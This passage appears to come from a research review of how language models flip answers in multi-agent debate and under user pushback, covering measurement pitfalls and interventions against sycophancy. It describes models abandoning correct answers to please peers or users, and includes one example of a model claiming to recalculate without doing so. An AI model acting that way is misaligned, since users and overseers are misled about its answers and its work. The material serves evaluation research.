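The effect of argument length varied by model in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment. Going from one sentence to ten raised the flip rate by 10.5 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 9.5 points in Qwen3.5-9B. The three most stable models flipped slightly less often with ten sentences, but those differences could be due to chance. In Llama-3.3-70B, three sentences were less effective than either one or ten. The average flip rate over all models changed little, from 48.4% to 50.2%. Word limits also had no simple effect on Agarwal and Khanna's judges.

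Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, reach a conclusion with fewer caveats. They studied representative agents, which make a decision after hearing from others, and report that the length of adversaries' arguments strongly influenced that decision. They call this the "dominant speaker effect". They also report that the number of adversaries, their apparent expertise and their style of argument had similar effects, and that performance fell steadily as the pressure increased.

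A longer argument takes up more of the conversation, which is how a dominant speaker ordinarily prevails, but it usually contains more reasons as well. Nikeghbal and colleagues told each argument's author to defend the wrong option and attack each of the others. One sentence has room for little more than an assertion, while ten can cover all four options, add technical detail and repeat the conclusion. A model that flips more often after ten sentences may be responding to any of these.

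Extra content can also weaken an argument for a false answer, because it is likely to add false statements, and a capable reader needs to notice only one. This might be why the most stable models didn't flip more often with longer arguments, although their results are too uncertain to show it.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, an experimenter would have to compare the same reasons with and without padding that adds nothing, and also compare different reasons at the same length. Added words alone can evidently make a model either more or less likely to adopt a wrong answer. The generic text in Hao and colleagues' planted messages, which comes close to padding, made GPT-4o more likely to do so but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely.

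Nikeghbal and colleagues partly separated the effect of an argument's content from that of its length. For each question, they chose the ten-sentence argument, from any of the models, that had overturned the most correct answers. The average flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, although the number of sentences stayed the same. Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, more than twice the effect of going from one sentence to ten. GPT-5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 21.3% to 23.6%.

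Part of that rise comes from the selection, because the researchers tested the chosen arguments on the same seven models they had used to choose them. The arguments might work less well on another model. They also had the same number of sentences, but not necessarily the same number of words. Even so, some ten-sentence arguments were clearly much more effective than others, so word count can't be used to measure an argument's strength.

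### How stubbornness changes accuracy

Uniform stubbornness, which lowers h and b by the same factor, shrinks the effect of a debate but never reverses it. Whether that helps depends on the starting accuracy. The table starts with the rates from the worked example and halves them twice.

| h and b | Starting accuracy 60% | Starting accuracy 80% | Starting accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | +6 points | −2 points | −6 points |
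| 5% and 15% | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| 2.5% and 7.5% | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The same increase in stubbornness lowers a group's final accuracy by three points if the group starts at 60% and raises it by three points if the group starts at 90%. A fall by half in harmful flips therefore doesn't show that the agents have become better debaters.

If switching rates stay fixed from round to round, stubbornness that lowers both rates by the same proportion only delays the loss of accuracy. With both rates halved, the group that starts at 80% accuracy takes two rounds to lose about as much as it would otherwise lose in one.

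Real models resist harmful and beneficial flips to different degrees. Against the six unanimous peers planted by Qu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B made about a fifth as many harmful flips per correct answer as Qwen2.5-7B, but only a twentieth as many beneficial flips per wrong answer. Gemma looks safer if one counts only the correct answers it lost, but its resistance prevented a larger share of beneficial flips than of harmful ones.

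Stubbornness raises the ratio of b to h only if agents are more stubborn about correct answers than wrong ones. One way to achieve this is to make an agent's stubbornness depend on the probability it gives its answer. Suppose that 100 agents answer a yes/no question, each facing a peer who disagrees, and 80 are right. Twenty of the right agents and fifteen of the wrong ones are unsure. If 40% of the unsure agents flip and the others keep their answers, there are eight harmful flips and six beneficial ones, as in the worked example.

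If all the unsure agents become half as likely to flip, there are four harmful flips and three beneficial ones, and accuracy still falls by one point. Suppose instead that only the least sure agents, ten right and twelve wrong, remain open to persuasion. If they still flip at the original 40% rate, they make an average of four harmful flips and 4.8 beneficial ones, and accuracy rises by 0.8 points. Both cases have the same number of harmful flips, but the second has more beneficial ones.

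The improvement depends on wrong agents being less confident than right ones. That was true of Gemma 3 12B on questions about the latitudes of cities, but on a question that invites a common misconception, the wrong agents may be the most confident. The same rule would then make them less likely to correct their errors and leave the correct agents open to persuasion.

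## How wording and answer format change the measured flip rate

How often a model flips also depends on how the experimenters word the challenge and what answer format they ask for. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) varied such choices on eleven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

In their study, a user, not a debating peer, pushes back with a single sentence that gives no reasons. The study's flip rates and model ranking therefore don't apply to debates, where agents read each other's reasoning. The lessons about measurement should carry over, because anyone who runs a debate must also choose questions, a prompt and an answer format. The speaker may also matter less than one would expect. In Hu and Qu's experiment on small open models, assertions with no speaker overturned as many correct answers as assertions from named peers, though frontier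 models may behave differently.

### The same answer with and without a challenge

Huang and Zhang gave the models 240 very short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 trial runs. The researchers then replayed the conversation, including the model's answer, and added a line from the user: "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Sonnet 5 changed its verdict to "wrong". When they left out that line but still asked for a final answer, its verdict stayed "acceptable".

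The replay without the line is the control. The effect of a line is the *matched difference*:

effect = average over questions of (share of answers changed with the line − share changed without it)

If a model changes 30% of its answers when the prompt includes the line under test and 12% when it doesn't, the line's effect is 18 percentage points. The prompt without the line is the control. It serves the same purpose as a reflection control and is otherwise identical to the test prompt.

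The researchers did not treat any verdict on these stories as correct, so the results show only how easily a model changes its verdict, not whether the change is harmful or beneficial.

### Stating the opposite view or disputing the answer

Three of the lines stated the opposite verdict with increasing confidence. Three others challenged the answer without proposing a verdict: "Are you sure?", "I don't think your answer is right" and "I'm certain your answer is not right".

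The models ranked similarly across lines of the same kind, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 among the three opinions and 0.88 among the three disputes. Between an opinion and a dispute, the average was −0.01 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.21), so knowing which models give way to a stated opinion is almost no help in predicting which give way to a dispute. These correlations cover ten models and exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study later.

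| Model | User is "fairly confident" of the opposite view | User doesn't think the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

With the first line, GPT-5-mini was the easiest of the four models to sway and Sonnet 4.6 the hardest, but with the second line, Sonnet 4.6 moved three times as much as GPT-5-mini. Both lines favour the same verdict, since there are only two verdicts to choose from. A second test with reworded lines and 80 new stories again found a difference between the two kinds of challenge, though a less clear one.

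A more confident user wasn't always more persuasive. As the user went from hesitant to fairly confident to certain, the effect on Sonnet 5 rose from 18.5 to 25.8 to 31.2 points, while the effect on Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.6 to 14.4 to 10.8. The effect on GPT-5-mini was largest when the user was fairly confident. An experiment with a single model could therefore show that persuasiveness rises with confidence, falls with it, or rises and then falls.

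Opus 5 barely changed its answers in response to any stated opinion. GPT-6 Astra, tested on its own first answers, flipped twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?". Astra's reasoning can't be switched off, but most of the other models ran without reasoning, so the comparison is uneven. There were no correct answers to check against, so we can't tell whether these two models hold their positions for good reasons or would also resist a valid correction.

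#### Naming an answer

On questions with more than two options, a challenge that names an answer also gives the model an answer to adopt. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that this distorted the results of SycEval, a benchmark of how often models give in to users. SycEval compares objections raised before a model answers with objections raised afterwards and attributes the difference in results to timing, but in its two mildest forms of objection, only the early version names an alternative answer.

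Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and ran five tests on three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the early ones had less effect in three of the five tests, the reverse of SycEval's result.

The next table shows late objections on multiple-choice questions. The answer named in an objection was wrong if the model had been right, and right if the model had been wrong.

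| Model | Correct answers lost, no answer named → named | Wrong answers corrected, no answer named → named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% → 43.5% | 12.1% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% → 1.0% | 13.8% → 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% → 59.2% | 44.2% → 96.0% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, h exceeds b when the user only objects, but b is well above h when the user names an answer. A model told only that it is wrong must still find the right option among the others, whereas a model given the right option can just agree.

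Debating peers almost always name an answer, so the second figure in each pair is closer to what happens in a debate. It still overstates how often debate would correct wrong answers, because peers often don't have the right answer.

### Undecided and settled questions

Huang and Zhang ran each model 21 times on every story before challenging it. They counted a story as settled for a model if all 21 verdicts agreed, and as undecided if at least four went against the majority. On average, the fairly confident opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on undecided stories than on settled ones. For "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was 36.5 points.

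The opinion moved Sonnet 5 by 91.7 points on its ten undecided stories and by 17.5 points on the settled ones. If those two rates held elsewhere, the same model would show an effect of about 25 points on a test with 10% undecided questions and about 55 points on a test with 50%.

Most stories were settled, meaning the model gave the same answer in all 21 runs, so even small effects on them added up. Settled stories accounted for 53% to 61% of the total effect in the three models most influenced by stated opinions. A model that answers the same way in every run may still change that answer under pressure.

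Debate researchers often discard questions on which the agents initially agree, since there is nothing to debate. Discarding them leaves mostly undecided questions and raises the flip rate.

An undecided model also tends to return to its usual answer. When the replayed conversation contained a verdict the model rarely gave, the fairly confident line raised the rate of switching back to the usual one by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models. The content of the line made little difference. Even when the user agreed with the rare verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna switched away from it about 39% of the time.

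In a debate among copies of one model, the lone dissenter often holds the model's less common answer, so it may return to the more common one for reasons unrelated to its peers' arguments. If the more common answer is right, the switch looks like a successful correction.

### Yes/no questions and formatting instructions

In the results so far, the models wrote free replies that ended with a verdict. Huang and Zhang also asked two yes-or-no questions, "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?" A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of them, so its two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%.

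Without a challenge, they nearly did, and the largest deviation on the moral stories was 6.6 points. Under pressure, the sum usually fell because the models became more likely to say no whichever question they got. The shift toward "no" was statistically clear in 37 of 90 combinations of model and line, compared with nine for "yes". The largest shift was 26.4 points, in Sonnet 4.6 when the user was certain of the opposite view.

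A tendency to answer "no" can change the measured flip rate even when the model hasn't changed its mind. A model that has judged an action acceptable flips by answering "no" to "Was the action acceptable?" or "yes" to "Was the action wrong?" A 26-point lean toward "no", split evenly between the two questions, would add 13 points to the flip rate on the first and subtract 13 on the second. Averaging the flip rates from both questions removes the distortion, unless one of the rates is already close to 0% or 100%.

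The answer format also affected the comparison between models. With yes/no answers, the correlation between models' flip rates under opinions and under disputes rose from about zero to 0.65. When Huang and Zhang used only the question where answering "yes" counts as a flip, the correlation was 0.34. Part of the apparent agreement between the two kinds of pressure may therefore come from a shared tendency to answer "no".

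The position of a formatting instruction can also change the flip rate. Gupta and colleagues told models to reply with only a letter, either in the original question or in the user's later objection. Moving the instruction from the objection to the question raised the share of correct answers lost by 19.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. The evidence for this difference between the models is tentative. The difference is statistically significant under the test Gupta and colleagues preferred, but not under a stricter one that allows for all 41 comparisons in the paper, and the two versions of the instruction differed slightly in wording.

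### Checking the answer or giving in

To test whether pressure improves answers, Huang and Zhang used questions about a small program with two counters, x and y, because these questions have a known solution. In each round, the program adds y to x if x is even or subtracts y if x is odd, keeps the remainder after dividing the result by a fixed number, and then increases y. The model must say whether x ends up above or below a given value after, say, 54 rounds. They tested six models this way. Opus 5 made too few mistakes in a pilot to be useful, and they did not run the test on Astra.

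For each problem, they challenged both right and wrong answers from the same model. The *truth effect* is the effect of the line on wrong answers minus its effect on right ones. It is close to b − h after subtracting from each rate the flips that would have happened anyway.

A model's tendency to return to its usual answer could bias this comparison. The model tends to correct a wrong answer on problems it normally solves and to switch away from a right answer on problems it normally gets wrong. Huang and Zhang therefore calculated the difference separately for the two kinds of problem and weighted them equally, so that the two biases should cancel.

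For Sonnet 4.6, under the fairly confident opinion, the difference was 60.7 points on problems it usually solved and 41.4 on those it usually got wrong, which gives a truth effect of +51.1. Under "I don't think your answer is right", the truth effect was +65.2. The model evidently redid the calculation when the user objected. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies wrote out at least three intermediate values. Under four of the six civil challenges, 70% to 91% of replies did, and between 85% and 94% of those ended with the right answer.

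The line expressing a fairly confident opinion had a truth effect of −16.5 points on Haiku 4.5 (95% interval −24.7 to −7.5), meaning it added more harmful flips than beneficial ones, each as a share of the answers that could flip that way. When Haiku showed no calculation in response to this line, it flipped 98% of the time. In one reply, it wrote that it would recalculate "more carefully" but showed no new calculation and replaced a correct answer with a wrong value for x.

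Haiku's negative figure may partly reflect a ceiling effect. The opinion overturned most of its answers, right or wrong. If Haiku already corrected more of its wrong answers than it lost of its right ones in the control, the opinion had fewer wrong answers left to overturn. The direction also depended on the wording, as Haiku's truth effect was +17.5 after a simple "Are you sure?"

A single flip rate would hide the difference between these two models and wouldn't show why Sonnet 4.6 improved. The user gave no argument, so the gain came from the second calculation. In a debate, a peer's objection might help in the same way even if its reasoning is worthless.

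### Derivations that protect an answer

An agent in a debate usually sees its own earlier reasoning, which can make its answer harder to overturn. Huang and Zhang tested this by replacing Sonnet 4.6's answers to 21 arithmetic problems with their own texts. Some texts contained the whole calculation, round by round, and others gave only the final value and verdict.

A challenge raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 abandoned a correct answer by 4 to 6 percentage points when the answer included its full derivation, and by 17 to 32 points when it included only the value and verdict.

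A flawed derivation also protected a wrong answer. The researchers introduced a mistake in one round and carried it through to a wrong result. Compared with the wrong value alone, this derivation reduced the effect of the challenge "I don't think your answer is right" by 29.2 points and that of "Are you sure?" by 41.1 points.

Under those two lines, Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the flawed derivation more often (57% and 38% of cases) than it abandoned the sound one (6% and 4%). In 39% of a sample of its replies to flawed derivations, it identified the corrupted round or the value that should have been there, and it corrected the answer in all of those replies.

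Some of the protection had little to do with the calculation. A text of similar length that only said someone had checked the work gave about a third of the derivation's protection against the stated opinion and three quarters of its protection against the mild dispute. The results varied on new problems. Flawed derivations again protected wrong answers in Sonnet 4.6, but the protection of right answers was too uncertain to confirm. In Haiku 4.5, a derivation of either kind made the answer easier to overturn when the user stated the opposite view.

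### Agent count, temperature and peer order

Debate settings can also change the flip count. Hao and colleagues varied several of them with GPT-4o on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

| Setting | Answers changed alone | Strict conformity, among agents that kept their answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, temperature 0 | 39.2% | 29.2% |
| Peers' answers in shuffled order | 39.8% | 27.2% |
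| Reworded prompt | 34.6% | 25.6% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 45.8% | 25.9% |
| Temperature 1 | 47.3% | 27.0% |
| Three agents | 42.2% | 20.8% |
| Seven agents | 39.0% | 25.9% |
| Nine agents | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| Eleven agents | 38.5% | 32.6% |

The 95% interval for strict conformity in the first row runs from 24.2% to 34.4%. The figures for all other settings except three agents fall within that range, so most of these differences could be noise. The three-agent figure may be low because each agent has only two peers and therefore fewer answers to adopt.

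When agents saw their peers' answers, the reworded prompt lowered the share of answers that changed from 46.5% to 41.4%. It lowered the share that changed without peers by almost as much, so the gap between the two conditions was similar, at 7.2 points with the original wording and 6.8 with the new one. Without the no-peer control, the drop could be mistaken for weaker peer influence.

GPT-4o changed its answer nearly twice as often when told to "reconsider" as when given a neutral request. Wynn and colleagues promised a payoff for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce harmful flips.

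It is unclear how the number of agents affects accuracy. On 60 questions that were in dispute at every group size, seeing peers' answers raised individual accuracy by 2.3 percentage points with three agents, 8.4 with five, 2.4 with nine (from 32.6% to 35.0%), and 15.3 with eleven (from 34.5% to 49.8%). These gains show no steady trend, and 60 questions are too few to establish one. A study that tested only one group size could have reported a large benefit or almost none.

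### Replies without a readable answer

A scoring program that counts unreadable replies as wrong can record false beneficial flips as well as false harmful ones.

Suppose 80 of 100 agents are right and none changes its mind. If the program can't read ten of the right answers in round 0 but can read them in round 1, recorded accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The program counts ten beneficial flips among the 30 answers it had marked wrong, so b is 33%. If it can read those ten answers in round 0 but not in round 1, it counts ten harmful flips among 80 right answers, so h is 12.5%.

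Batra and colleagues left out questions with unreadable answers. This removes false flips but may also remove difficult questions, on which models write longer replies. Counting an unreadable reply as no change hides real flips.

In Huang and Zhang's test with planted moral verdicts, 510 replies from Opus 5 stopped at the length limit. They sent the prompts again with twice the limit and recovered 509 answers, 319 of them flips. Excluding these replies would have discarded mostly flips, and scoring them as unchanged would have been worse because it would have counted those flips as non-flips. Elsewhere they excluded unreadable replies but also calculated the results with all of them assigned to one side, and the main effects for the yes/no and lettered formats kept their direction.

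A model used to score answers can also make mistakes. Gupta and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5-7B judge with four human annotators. When the judge disagreed with the majority of annotators, it nearly always marked a correct answer as incorrect. Such errors largely cancel when a researcher compares two conditions, but if the judge accepts a correct answer before the debate and rejects it afterwards, the study counts a harmful flip that didn't happen. The annotators hardly agreed on how to score truncated replies.

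### What a flip study should report

At a minimum, a study should report the following:

- **The number of flips in each direction, with the number of right and wrong answers at the start.** When Gupta and colleagues moved a request for a concise answer from the objection to the question, Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of following the user fell by only 5.1 points. Its harmful flip rate fell from 54.7% to 42.8%.
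- **The same counts for a control without peers.** On the longest arithmetic problems in Huang and Zhang's test, Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any challenge.
- **The full prompts.** An earlier wording of "I don't think your answer is right" changed the effect on Sonnet 5 by 20.2 points on the same stories.
- **The answer format, with results for both phrasings of any yes/no question.** That same dispute moved Haiku 4.5 by 21.7 points when it replied freely and by 4.2 points when it had to say yes or no.
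- **Results from repeated runs, separated by how settled the first answers were.** Hao and colleagues selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept a correct answer after seeing a peer's wrong one. In new runs with different prompts and materials, it adopted the wrong answer in 45.5% of them.
- **The number of agents, how many peers supported each answer, and whether any peer was right.** Adjusting for peer support halved the apparent advantage of beneficial flips in Hao and colleagues' main experiment.
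- **The length limit, and the number of unreadable replies in each round and condition.** Without a request for brevity, 88.5% of Qwen3-4B's replies in one of Gupta and colleagues' tests stopped before the end, so the researchers didn't use that condition to support any claim.

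## Attempts to prevent harmful flips without losing corrections

Forbidding agents to change their answers would eliminate both harmful flips and corrections. An intervention makes agents more selective only if it lowers h by a larger proportion than b. The payoff prompt that Wynn and colleagues tried didn't reliably lower h. Several other instructions do, but they usually lower b by a similar proportion. Training has sometimes made agents more selective.

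### Predicting who will flip

One approach is to intervene only with the agents most likely to go wrong. Hao and colleagues tried to identify them among their GPT-4o agents before the agents read one another's answers. Their statistical model used three measures of the probability GPT-4o assigned to its own answer, the length of its reasoning, and five measures of how the group's first answers were divided.

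They measured the quality of the predictions by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen agent that switched a higher risk score than a randomly chosen agent that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC was 0.804 for predicting whether an agent would adopt any peer's answer, but only 0.661 for predicting whether it would give up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one. The second task is harder because it also depends on whether the first answer was right, which the nine quantities indicate only weakly. GPT-4o's average confidence rating for its own answers was 99.5 out of 100 when it was right and 97.2 when it was wrong.

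How the group's answers are split is the main predictor of harmful flips. Among correct agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone, four measures of peer disagreement predicted these flips with an AUC of 0.789. The remaining measures, including confidence, had an AUC of 0.479, no better than guessing.

Peer disagreement is a weak predictor of whether a flip will be harmful or beneficial, because an agent with no supporters is more likely to switch but also more likely to be wrong. The rates at each level of peer support in the main experiment imply about 67 harmful and 107 beneficial switches by agents with no supporters, and about 48 harmful and 51 beneficial switches by agents with three. The chance of such a switch was 63% with no supporters and 10% with three, but the beneficial share of the switches differed much less, at 61% and 52%. Choosing the agents most likely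 to switch therefore also selects many that are about to correct a mistake.

### An instruction to think independently

Hao and colleagues then tested an instruction that told agents to re-evaluate the question independently and not to switch merely because others had chosen a different option. Agents were to change their answer only if they could find a concrete reason why it was wrong and the alternative was better.

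In the first test, the researchers used the correct answers to select 1,466 agents that had started out right and had kept their answers when reconsidering alone. They ranked these agents by predicted risk of harmful conformity and applied the instruction to three groups of 294.

| Group | Adopted a peer's wrong answer, without → with the instruction | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 52.7% → 39.1% | 42.5% → 57.1% |
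| Random | 21.8% → 20.1% | 74.5% → 78.6% |
| Lowest risk | 7.1% → 6.8% | 89.1% → 91.8% |

In the high-risk group, harmful conformity fell by 13.6 points (95% interval 7.5 to 19.7). The changes in the other two groups were not statistically significant. Every agent in this test was right at the start, so the test could not measure lost corrections, and telling the agents to repeat their first answers would have raised accuracy to 100%.

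The second test didn't use the correct answers. The researchers ranked all 5,200 agents by their predicted chance of adopting any peer's answer and gave the instruction to the top fifth. Among these 1,040 agents, the rate of harmful adoptions fell by 1.44 percentage points, beneficial ones by 2.12 and wrong-to-wrong ones by 5.48. That amounts to about 15 correct answers kept, 22 corrections lost and 57 switches between wrong answers prevented, which wouldn't have changed accuracy.

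Accuracy in the group fell by 0.77 points, with an interval from −3.46 to +2.02, so the test is too imprecise to rule out a small gain. But it shows that, in practice, the instruction mostly affected agents that were wrong and would have stayed wrong, a group the first test left out.

### Debating only when confidence is low

Another approach is to skip the debate when the first answer is probably right. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called DOWN. One agent answers the question, and the program computes a confidence score, usually the average probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. If the score exceeds a threshold, that answer is final. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and each agent revises its answer after reading the other two agents' answers and confidence scores. A vote or a judge model then decides the final answer.

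Eo and colleagues report what share of changed answers were corrections. They used StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. The answers are all yes or no, so every change was either harmful or beneficial.

| Model | Ordinary debate | DOWN |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| Mixture of the three | 69.2% | 52.7% |

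The best result, 87.43% for Llama-3.3-70B, looks like strong evidence that its agents can tell good arguments from bad. However, the choice of questions can raise this share even if the agents respond to their peers exactly as before. On yes/no questions, the share of flips that are beneficial is

(1 − p)b / ((1 − p)b + ph)

If debate turns 10% of right answers wrong (h) and 30% of wrong answers right (b), as in the worked example, 43% of the flips are corrections when initial accuracy is 80%. If the program sends only doubtful answers to debate, and 30% of those are right, the share rises to 87.5%. It rises even though h and b stay the same, because more of the debated answers start out wrong.

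Skipping debate when models are confident in their answers protects many correct ones. This requires confidence to be lower on wrong answers, and even then the benefit varied. When Eo and colleagues added only this rule to ordinary debate, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on a 229-question test rose from 80.35% to 83.41%, a gain of seven correct answers, while Qwen-2.5-72B's fell from 79.91% to 79.48%, a loss of one.

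The 87.43% is also hard to reconcile with the size of the test. That exact percentage requires at least 167 changed answers, including at least 146 corrections, but Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.35% alone and so had only about 45 wrong answers to correct. The figure may count several responses per question, but the paper gives no counts. The paper also claims that DOWN had a higher correction rate in every configuration, but ordinary debate had the higher rate in the mixed team.

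Sharing confidence scores might make agents more selective about changing their answers. When the researchers removed the scores from DOWN's debates among Llama-3.1-8B agents, accuracy fell from 71.18% to 68.12%, a difference of seven questions. But the single agent scored 70.74% without debate, so the full method got one more question right.

Asking a model to state its confidence may also make it easier to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found this effect in persuasion experiments on six models. DOWN avoids the problem when it can read a model's probabilities directly, but otherwise it has to ask for a score.

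### Six interventions and both kinds of flip

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested interventions on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone, then saw the question again with answers from four scripted peers. The peers were all wrong if the model had been right, and all correct if it had been wrong. *Resistance* is the share of correct answers the model kept, and *receptivity* is the share of wrong answers it corrected.

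The table shows average results on MMLU, with resistance converted into the share of correct answers lost. The last column is corrections divided by losses.

| Intervention | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 59.6% | 2.4 |
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | 23.6% | 55.9% | 2.4 |
| Ignore how the peers framed their answers | 20.0% | 53.8% | 2.7 |
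| Act as a confident, independent expert | 20.6% | 50.1% | 2.4 |
| Change only for a specific reason | 20.2% | 48.9% | 2.4 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 17.2% | 44.3% | 2.6 |
| Work through the question step by step | 22.5% | 61.8% | 2.7 |

The five interventions other than step-by-step reasoning reduced corrections as well as losses. Hussain and Nielbo plotted these and the untreated condition on a graph of resistance against receptivity, and the points fell close to a downward-sloping line. They found similar lines on GPQA and on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without answer options. A good fit to only six points per line is limited evidence, but the slope was also negative for nearly every individual model.

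The instruction to reconsider the question on its merits reduced losses of correct answers by 7.9 points and corrections by 15.3 points. As proportions, these reductions were similar, at 31% and 26%, which is almost what would happen if the models had become uniformly less likely to change their answers. On GPQA, the same instruction reduced losses by 14% and corrections by 23%, so the ratio of corrections to losses fell. None of the five raised this ratio consistently across the three datasets.

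The instruction to change only for a specific reason is especially informative because Hussain and Nielbo wrote it to favour neither the model's answer nor the majority's. Like the similar instruction that Hao and colleagues used, it reduced both kinds of flip. The peers gave only their answers, so nothing in their replies distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An instruction can make a model rely less on its peers, but it adds no information about which peers to rely on.

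The second prompt did not include these models' own first answers. In an ordinary debate, the prompt usually includes the agent's earlier answer, which would probably make the agent less likely to switch in either direction.

#### When reasoning helped in both directions

Step-by-step reasoning can supply new information. Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU into 20 subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mainly on recall.

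| Subjects | Correct answers lost, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers corrected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Can be worked out | 29.3% → 22.1% | 62.9% → 72.5% |
| Depend on recall | 23.7% → 22.9% | 57.9% → 56.7% |

In the first row, the ratio of corrections to losses rises from 2.1 to 3.3. Both improvements are statistically significant, though the interval for the gain in corrections runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points. The researchers defined the two groups after seeing that reasoning helped on some datasets and not others, which usually weakens a result. However, a rater given only the written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

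On GPQA, reasoning had an effect similar to that of the other interventions. It reduced switches from right to wrong answers by 4.7 points, but it also reduced switches from wrong to right by 10.0 points. The models answered only 36.9% of these questions correctly when working alone, so their own derivations were probably unreliable.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning made models better judges of their peers, because nearly all the models had to give their first answers immediately, without working, and no condition had them reason without peers. If they had been allowed to reason alone, they may have solved some of the extra problems they corrected. Users would benefit from those corrections either way, but the peers would be unnecessary if the models could have made them alone.

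### Training models to hold firm

Training can change behaviour more than a sentence in a prompt can, though the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, GPT-4o-mini resisted persuasion in 98.6% of cases after fine-tuning on examples of persuasion, and Mistral-7B's resistance rose from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%. These figures don't show whether the training also reduced switches from wrong answers to right ones.

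*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the corrections lost by suppressing sycophancy in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The pressure came from a user, as in Huang and Zhang's study. If the model had answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it had answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the correct answer.

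They trained the models on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Some models learned to keep correct answers under pressure, some to use the notes, and some to do both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), claims to verify (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). Each cell gives two changes in percentage points, first in the share of correct answers lost and then in the share of wrong answers corrected.

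| Training | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −26.6, +0.1 | −41.9, +9.6 | −32.9, −53.7 | −25.9, −18.3 |
| Use evidence | +20.7, +7.8 | −26.4, +11.5 | +4.2, −12.5 | +11.7, +15.0 |
| Both | −20.8, +11.9 | −46.9, +13.5 | −26.4, +0.9 | +11.1, +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model only to resist pressure prevented far more corrections than harmful flips. On PopQA, the same training reduced harmful flips and increased corrections. Joint training improved both outcomes in nine of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. One of the nine was a negligible gain for Qwen3-8B. That model had rarely given in to pressure before training, and it gave in more often afterwards on the other three datasets.

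The successful cases in Ma and colleagues' experiment show that the trade-off they emphasise isn't inevitable. It is unclear whether those gains would carry over to debate, where mistaken peers also give reasons. In this experiment, the wrong answers always came with a bare challenge and the right ones with a reference note. A model could therefore improve in both directions by learning to ignore challenges and trust notes, without learning to tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

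The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause of the trade-off. On TruthfulQA, the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in and the 50 that contributed most to using evidence had between 32 and 45 neurons in common, depending on the model. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) likewise report that components that support deference to a user also matter for updating on information in general.

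Ma and colleagues compared each kind of message with a prompt that contained no second message, so neurons that respond to any follow-up would appear in both groups and may account for some of the overlap they found. A neutral follow-up would have controlled for this. They also tried to adjust the models' internal activity so that the models would use evidence more often without giving in more often. This worked in five of 36 settings at first and in 10 after they removed the overlap between the adjustment for giving in and the one for using evidence, though the gains were modest.

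### Training models to resist and accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) gives the clearest example of avoiding the trade-off, and one of the earliest. The researchers trained models on conversations in which both right and wrong answers came with arguments. They had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether its answer was correct and how many correct answers followed from it, then trained the models to prefer higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from examples of resisting persuasion, one only from examples of accepting it, and one from an equal mix.

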